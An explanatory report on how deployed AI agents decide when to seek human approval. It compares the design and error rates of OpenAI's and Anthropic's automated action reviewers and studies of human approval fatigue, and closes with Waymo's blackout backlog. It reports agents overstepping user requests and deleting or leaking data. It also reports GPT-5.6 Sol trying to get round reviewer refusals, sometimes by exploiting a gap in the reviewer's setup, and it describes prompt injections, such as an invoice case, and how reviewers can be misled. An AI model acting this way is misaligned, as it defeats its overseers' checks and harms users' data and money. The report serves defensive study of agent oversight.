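Anthropic had Claude score tool calls for autonomy and risk, and only 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked before every call would ask its user about 125 questions for each irreversible action. To judge whether agents ask at the right times, researchers would need to know how often they stop before irreversible actions and how often they go ahead with other actions without asking.

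## How do deployed language-model agents decide which actions need approval?

Developers of commercial agents sort actions into kinds, such as reading a file, sending an email or deleting a database, and write rules about which kinds need approval. The agents do not calculate an expected loss before each action, but the rules still reflect the three factors in the expected-harm formula. Actions that are easy to undo usually go ahead, and actions that could do serious harm need a check. An action is less likely to need approval if the user has clearly asked for it.

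Products differ mainly in what applies the rules. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 to carry out tasks on websites, itself decided when to ask the user. Claude Code sends most potentially harmful actions to a separate reviewer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also use a reviewer, but only for actions that would take it outside its sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network and commands it can reach.

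### An agent trained to ask

OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT agent to pause before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The user could then review what the agent had prepared and approve or correct it. For a few kinds of task, including bank transfers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse instead of asking.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for approval in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an understatement, because the test wrongly marked many cases as failures. The agent did better on the most consequential actions, asking every time before completing a financial transaction or editing permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. It was less reliable at refusing high-stakes financial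 tasks, which it did 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the latest version of its predecessor, Operator.

The confirmation scores measure recall, the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent asked first. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, so high recall alone doesn't show good judgement. When OpenAI (2025) gave Operator a newer model in May 2025, recall rose only slightly, from 92% to 94%, with 100% on financial transactions.

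A second safeguard, Watch Mode, switched on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, whether or not the agent recognised a particular action as dangerous. It stayed on for the rest of the task, and the agent paused automatically whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This could give the user a chance to catch a mistake that the agent had failed to ask about, although a user can have the right window open without paying attention.

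This extra layer mattered because someone who hijacks an agent may also stop it from asking for approval. Without OpenAI's other defences, the model behind ChatGPT agent resisted only 67% of the prompt injections that told it to fetch and leak sensitive data, in tests based on attacks that testers had devised.

By 2026, OpenAI had moved the list of actions that need confirmation out of training and into the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the company trains the model to follow whatever confirmation policy it receives. This lets OpenAI change the policy quickly when a problem appears and lets developers who build on the model supply their own, though a separate OpenAI policy still covers high-risk actions.

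GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its release, had slightly lower recall than the earlier GPT-5.2. It asked before 98% of financial transactions, 99% of high-stakes messages and 93% of other actions that called for a question, compared with 100%, 100% and 94% for GPT-5.2. At 98%, an agent that makes 50 purchases will, on average, make one of them without asking.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, is more informative because it measures harm instead of questions. OpenAI put its models into realistic copies of workplace software, including email, messaging and sales tools. The instructions were ambiguous and some of the resources looked alike, but every task had a safe route to completion. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without the written confirmation policy:

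| Tasks with an unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All kinds, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks, no policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks, with policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions but little more than a third of its data leaks. This is probably because a purchase is easy to recognise as needing approval, whereas an ordinary message can leak data if it includes the wrong details. GPT-6 Astra already avoided most of the harm without the policy, so it benefited much less, and the policy made no real difference to its leaks.

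OpenAI used to give its models extra instructions to avoid accidentally overwriting a user's files, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting data in 83% of the tests without those instructions, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5 with them. Each model finished the task without overwriting anything in 44% of cases.

### A second model checks the action

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, at first as a preview for teams (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Until then, users could approve actions one by one, confine the agent to a sandbox or turn off approval prompts.

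In auto mode, Claude Code first checks each action against a set of fixed rules. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately, as do commands the user has specifically allowed, such as running a code formatter. But Claude Code suspends any permission broad enough to cover almost everything. For example, permission to run all Python commands would in effect let the agent delete files or send data anywhere, because a Python script can do both.

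Edits in the project folder, the next tier, also run unchecked. Everything else, from shell commands to web requests, goes to the reviewer.

The reviewer begins with a fast check that outputs only "yes" (block the action) or "no" (allow it), with instructions to block when in doubt. If the output is "no", the action runs. If it is "yes", the same model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second output decides. Most actions pass the fast check, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning only when there is some sign of danger.

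In the March version, the reviewer compared each action with more than twenty block rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on unknown code or services, and bypassing other people's review. It then checked whether an exception applied, and finally whether the user had authorised the action. Anthropic instructed it to read authorisation narrowly, so anything the agent had chosen by itself counted as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" did not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. The rules also applied to what a command did, not just its wording, so if the agent wrote a script and then ran it, the reviewer had to judge the script's contents.

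Anthropic removes both the agent's explanations and its tool outputs from what the reviewer receives. A web page or file could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer, and removing tool outputs keeps those instructions from reaching it. A separate detector scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything that looks like a prompt injection.

In Anthropic's tests, a reviewer that received only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic added the user's messages as a compromise. When the reviewer also received the agent's explanations and the tool outputs, it did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

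When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the second agent receives the task as a user message, so everything it does looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user actually wrote. It checks again when the work comes back, in case the second agent has read a prompt injection.

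When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason and instructs it to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. The number of blocks triggers this escalation, so the agent doesn't have to detect that anything is wrong.

### What the error rates mean in practice

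Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most of the actions the reviewer blocks can be safe, because safe actions far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose the reviewer examines 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, it catches about 8 of the 10. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 safe actions, or about 40. Only one in six of the 48 blocked actions is then dangerous. If just one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about one in fifty blocked actions would be.

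In the same example, a reviewer using only the fast check would block about 850 safe actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones on average. Adding the slower check prevents roughly 810 false alarms but lets through about one more dangerous action, so it is worthwhile if a missed action does less harm than about 780 false alarms. If each false alarm delays the agent by ten seconds while it tries something else, 780 of them add up to a little over two hours. The slower check is therefore worth adding when the worst likely mistake is an hour of lost work, but not when the agent can reach a company's live database.

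If false alarms struck at random at this rate, three particular actions in a row would all be blocked by mistake about once in 16 million times, and it would take 5,000 reviewed actions on average to accumulate 20 false alarms. A session that reaches the limit of 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total therefore almost certainly has a persistent problem. The agent may keep attempting something dangerous, or the reviewer may not know that a certain server belongs to the user's company. Anthropic says in its documentation that missing information of this kind is the usual cause.

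The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because it rests on only 52 cases. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to about 9 of the 52 cases, which gives an interval from 9% to 30%. In the example with 10 dangerous actions, the reviewer might therefore miss one to three on average. The false-alarm rate is based on 10,000 cases, so its interval is much narrower, from 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic would need about 600 cases to estimate the miss rate to within three percentage points.

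The interval accounts for chance but not for bias in how Anthropic found the cases. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a reviewer to catch too. The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a more precise figure, but it applies to attempts that Anthropic generated rather than mistakes that an agent made while working.

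Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

### What Anthropic has changed since March

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which auto mode caught many more dangerous commands than human testers did. In the current version, auto mode is the default on every plan when people use Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Runs with no user present start in manual mode unless someone chooses another mode, and Claude Code denies any action that would need approval.

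The reviewer's rules now have four levels, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. "Hard deny" rules come first, and neither an exception nor the user's consent can waive them. "Soft deny" rules come next. A written exception can override them, and so can the user, but only by describing the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" is specific enough to let the agent overwrite the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" is too vague.

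Even a hard deny is written in ordinary language, so it works only if the model recognises that the rule applies. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a different kind of rule, which Claude Code matches against the command before involving the reviewer. Such a rule is predictable because no model has to interpret it, but an agent can easily sidestep it by accident. For example, a rule that requires a person's approval for commands beginning with "git push" does not match if the agent puts the project's folder between the two words. Using both kinds of rule makes sense, since a model can recognise an unusually worded command that an exact match would miss.

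Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes a condition for lifting it has been met. The reviewer rereads the conversation each time to find these limits, so a restriction is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it.

Some of the newer rules deal with uncertainty. If an agent tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and nothing in the reviewer's material shows what the variable contains, the reviewer blocks the command. It clears the command if the agent repeats it with the actual path written out. Similarly, before a command that might discard unsaved changes, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and passes the answer to the reviewer, because the same command is riskier when there is work to lose. If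 the reviewer fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

Anthropic made some of these changes after tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Apollo then retested it with additional attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the additional attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the changes work on unfamiliar attacks. It doesn't update the 17% figure for overeager actions, because those actions, unlike the attacks, aren't deliberately malicious.

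Anthropic also changed the reviewing model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March to Sonnet 5 by November, so the March figures apply to an earlier model as well as earlier rules.

Evidence from customers is weaker. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, as a sign that auto mode is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

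Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep going instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, which shifts some of the burden of judgement from the agent to the reviewer. The reviewer can take on only part of that burden, because it can stop a harmful command but won't ask the user which of two reasonable designs they had in mind.

### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit files in certain folders and run local commands, but can't access the network. Actions beyond these limits used to need the user's approval. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides whether to approve them.

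*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer examined them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

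The reviewer weighs the risk of an action against the user's authorisation. It can approve a low-risk action by itself, and a high-risk one if the user has authorised it clearly enough, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of how it runs Codex internally. Fixed rules handle some requests before any model is involved. For instance, Codex can read GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) outside the sandbox without review, and cannot reach websites that OpenAI has blocked.

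OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, lists the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. The extra context may include a persuasive explanation from the agent or an injection in a web page, either of which could mislead the reviewer. OpenAI and Anthropic used different models and tests, so we can't tell from their results which approach is better.

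After a refusal, Codex may continue only by a substantially safer route. Otherwise, it must stop and ask. It also interrupts the work after 3 refusals in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. Old refusals therefore eventually stop counting toward the second limit, whereas Claude Code's limit of 20 applies to all refusals in the session. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again with that approval in view and can still refuse.

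On synthetic examples of overeager behaviour, the reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions it should have. On synthetic prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data, it refused 99.3%. When Trębacz and colleagues included injections that deleted or altered data, the figure fell to 90.2%, but they often agreed with the reviewer's assessment that the missed cases were not serious. Comparing the 90.3% with Anthropic's 83% does not show that Codex has the better reviewer, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real.

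False alarms are harder to estimate. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on requests that OpenAI employees had approved, and it refused 0.9% of them. At that rate, 720 requests would produce six or seven refusals, about as many as the seven in the snapshot. So a user might have approved all seven of the refused actions, though that approval could have been a mistake.

The 90.3% also applies only to actions that reach the reviewer. If half of all dangerous actions took place inside the sandbox, the reviewer would stop about 45% of the total. The sandbox limits the harm from actions inside it, but it doesn't protect files Codex has permission to edit, which may include a week of somebody's work. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

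How well a reviewer protects against dangerous actions also depends on how the agent responds to a refusal. If the reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries three variations has a 27% chance of getting at least one through. The reviewer's mistakes on similar commands are probably not independent, which would lower that chance, but repeated attempts still help the agent. OpenAI tested this by starting its models just after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol mostly repeated a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup.

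When the obstacle was an ordinary access error or content warning instead of a refusal by the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but the results suggest that agents respect an explicit refusal much more reliably than they infer one from an error or warning.

One published test compares Auto-review with auto mode directly. Anthropic commissioned it from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026:

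| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, no reviewer | Attacks that succeeded, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |

Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The gap between the products comes mostly from the models, since Claude without a reviewer resisted more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol with one. Claude left auto mode's reviewer almost no attacks to catch, so the test provides very little evidence about how well that reviewer works. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, and GPT-6 Astra resists injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

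### Scoring several kinds of risk

Some research systems estimate risk more explicitly, as *ClawSentry* does with its six dimensions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives each action one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or send for review. It begins with 170 fixed rules and also looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. If the rules leave an action in doubt, an optional language model assesses it for data exposure, system impact, risk to passwords and keys, departure from the task, and reversibility. AgentTrust then keeps the more severe of the two results.

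In 300 test cases, AgentTrust's rules alone gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time but the right risk level, out of five, only 73.7% of the time. A wrong risk level can still lead to the right verdict, so this gap is less worrying than it looks. A bigger weakness is that Yang wrote both the rules and the correct answers. None of those answers was "send for review", so the test doesn't measure whether AgentTrust involves a person when it should.

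### Watching what a command does

All these reviewers are limited because they judge an action mainly from text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. Depending on a settings file in the project, the command can remove only the build files, or it can remove the source code and its entire history.

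The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. It backs up the agent's working environment, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A reviewer then receives a short report of these effects and the user's request. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the backup and gives the agent the reason.

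Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode and several other systems in October 2026. One set of 682 tasks contained ordinary requests that lead to harm if the agent carries them out in the obvious way. In another set of 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in harm:

| | Ordinary requests | Tools with hidden effects |
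|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code with Caper instead | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Auto mode prevented only a modest share of the harm. But Wu and colleagues used a small Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so they tested auto mode's design and rules, not the product that Anthropic's customers use. They also built the tasks with hidden effects to defeat a reviewer that relies on text. They left Codex out because most of the harm would have happened inside its sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

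Each tool with hidden effects had a harmless twin that the agent ran with the same command. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report of effects, but only 1.0% with it. When the model instead predicted the effects from the files involved, harm fell to 3.9%, slightly below the 7.8% with observed effects, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Observing the effects was therefore most useful for showing that a suspicious command was safe. A typical decision took about three seconds with or without the report.

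A tool could still behave well during the trial and cause harm later, which neither set of tasks tested. Caper also handles only commands whose effects it can reverse, which excludes sending emails and making payments. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to confirm both with the user.

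## Does handing the decision to a person make it safer?

Asking a user to confirm a payment makes it safer only if the user is present and attentive, and knows enough to judge. The simple act-or-ask rule assumes all of this. People often don't meet these conditions, and better prompts can only partly fix that.

### Do people notice a dangerous request?

Anthropic tested how much attention people pay to permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

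The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Adding the testers as a second check on auto mode would have raised the share stopped only slightly, to 89.6%, because they refused just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, since even testers who had just started missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If careless testers clicked through more prompts, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

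The study probably underestimates how well people would do at work. The code wasn't theirs, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also makes the product that did better in the comparison. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the comparison covers wrong approvals but not wrong refusals.

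Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may approve actions by hand because their work is riskier.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the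 task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants blocked 60% and Anthropic's testers 14%. Yan described each action in plain language instead of showing a command. The session was short, and more than a third of the requests were out of bounds, which gives people a reason to keep checking. The task also differed because some of the seven actions were harmless. Of the participants who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which may have been a sensible preference rather than a lapse.

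In another group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions by itself and asked about the other 10. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so being asked fewer questions didn't make them more careful, at least over a couple of minutes. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Writing rules didn't spare them the decisions, because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach when the assistant asked, and blocked only about 40% overall. Yan recruited some of this group separately, which weakens the comparison with the other groups.

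### What people do at work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If 99 commands in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and it is easy to change before the agent has started. The contrast suggests asking people about goals and methods, which they have opinions about, instead of single commands. Many rejections presumably just mean that the user preferred another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that users would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

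According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the prompt told the user too little, for instance by showing the command that runs a setup script but not what the script does.

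Developers describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

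Developers who review code carefully don't seem to take the same care when approving agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, the figure was still 61%. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show causation, but it gives little reason to think that warnings about risk would fix the problem.

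### What the person can see

Even an attentive person can approve a harmful action if the approval request leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

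The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
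| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence probably helped too, but compared with showing the full log, the adjusted difference could range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. In the invoice case, the person read a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The statement didn't label this a violation, so the person still had to compare it with the original instruction.

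Volunteers shown the best prompt still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the ordinary one. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes, so a developer could not give every routine command that much attention. The statements shown to the volunteers were also always correct. The software that would have to produce them detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, and a person relying on it would get no warning about the rest.

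### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

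The arrangement worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and that it suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. But SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

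City staff couldn't get through to Waymo either. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. One assistant for every 43 cars may be enough when the cars run into trouble independently, because few of them need help at the same time. But a blackout causes hundreds of them to request help at once.

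An invented example shows how quickly this gets out of hand. Suppose 800 cars each meet a dark signal every 3 minutes and ask for confirmation 5% of the time. They send

800 ÷ 3 × 0.05 = 13.3 requests a minute

If the staff can answer 10 a minute, they fall behind by 3.3 a minute at first. The queue then grows more slowly, because a car that is waiting doesn't reach any more signals. It would hold about 126 cars after an hour and eventually level off at 200, with a quarter of the fleet standing at junctions. A car that joined the queue at that point would wait 20 minutes. If the cars asked 3.5% of the time instead of 5%, the staff could keep up.

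The example has far more traffic than the real blackout did. In the blackout, 7,000 dark signals over six hours came to about 20 a minute. Waymo's cars must therefore have sent requests more than 5% of the time, sent them in bursts, or waited for a much slower service than the one in the example. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city how many remote operators the company has for each car.

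Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. He told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. The queue length supports his point about timing. After ten minutes the queue holds about 30 cars, which the staff could clear in three minutes if no more requests arrived. Waymo said it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. That is a fair reason not to cancel trips, but a weaker reason to accept new ones.

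More staff might not have been enough. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who took requests in the order they arrived might have been advising a car that couldn't move until another one did.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations early on, "out of an abundance of caution", and hadn't adapted them to a larger fleet. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. One decision about the region replaces hundreds about single junctions, but a car that misreads the cross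 traffic no longer has a person to correct it.

The change only helps with blackouts. Waymo paused its San Francisco service again on 18 November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### How fast a driver can take over

A driver sitting in the car is always available but may not be ready to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how people take back control. They define takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Heavier traffic slowed the response in one experiment,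 where young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a busy one.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning to give, because a minority of drivers take much longer. Drivers may also start to steer before they understand the situation. Researchers often use a warning of 7 seconds, but one early study found that drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of what was happening around them. Recommended warnings range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that they average almost 9 seconds, which is 6 seconds longer than a takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

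A car can give that much warning of something it knows about in advance. If the motorway ends in a kilometre, a car travelling at 130 km/h has 28 seconds. But handing over the decision is more dangerous, even with a competent driver, if the car first recognises a stationary obstacle 150 metres ahead. It then has about 4 seconds. If it held its speed, it would travel 98 metres before a driver with an average takeover time reacted. That leaves 52 metres, and the car needs about 81 to stop when braking at 8 m/s². If it had braked by itself immediately, it would have stopped with almost 70 metres to spare.

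Liang and colleagues find that warning the driver too early also makes outcomes worse, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long this particular driver will need, using signals such as where the driver is looking and whether their hands are on the wheel, and then add a margin. The car would then also have to estimate the driver's readiness, which it could get wrong.

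### Fewer questions and a safe default

A sandbox can reduce the number of questions by making many of them unnecessary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, a session with 100 prompts would have 16, well below the 50 after which the testers caught almost nothing.

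An agent can ask fewer questions if the user approves a whole plan instead of each step, but approving the plan is not enough. In the invoice example, the user's plan was fine, and the harm came from the agent's departure from it. An agent should therefore ask again before it departs from the plan, and state what the result would be. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers who had needed to stop an agent for changing more than they requested wanted an agent to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the other developers.

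A designer can also give the agent a budget for asking. Suppose an action has an expected loss L, a question costs c, and the person catches a share d of the harmful actions. Ignoring safe actions that the person wrongly refuses, a question saves d × L, so it is worthwhile only if

L > c/d

If the reviewer catches every bad action, asking is worthwhile when the expected loss from acting without review exceeds the loss from asking, which is the act-or-ask rule. If the reviewer catches only 60% of bad actions, the expected loss has to be 1.7 times the loss from asking. At 13.6% it has to be more than 7 times, and at 5%, 20 times. If reviewers do tire, every needless question also makes later ones less useful.

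*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a person reviewing up to 125 agent actions. The simulated reviewer is perfect for a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to 20%. When reliability began to fall after 25 reviews, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was sent. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. With 50 routine actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a system that sent most actions for review, and never against one that sent about a quarter.

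Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation can't be used to determine how many questions are too many. It also overestimates how well a fresh reviewer performs, given that Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start. It does show that a policy that looks more cautious can be less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out.

Once the budget is spent, or if nobody answers, the agent needs something safe to do. This is often easy for a coding agent, which can leave the database alone, save its work and continue with another part of the task, and the delay does little harm. A car has to reach a safe place before it stops. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal-risk condition should include a minimum standard, which a vehicle would not meet by simply pausing in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

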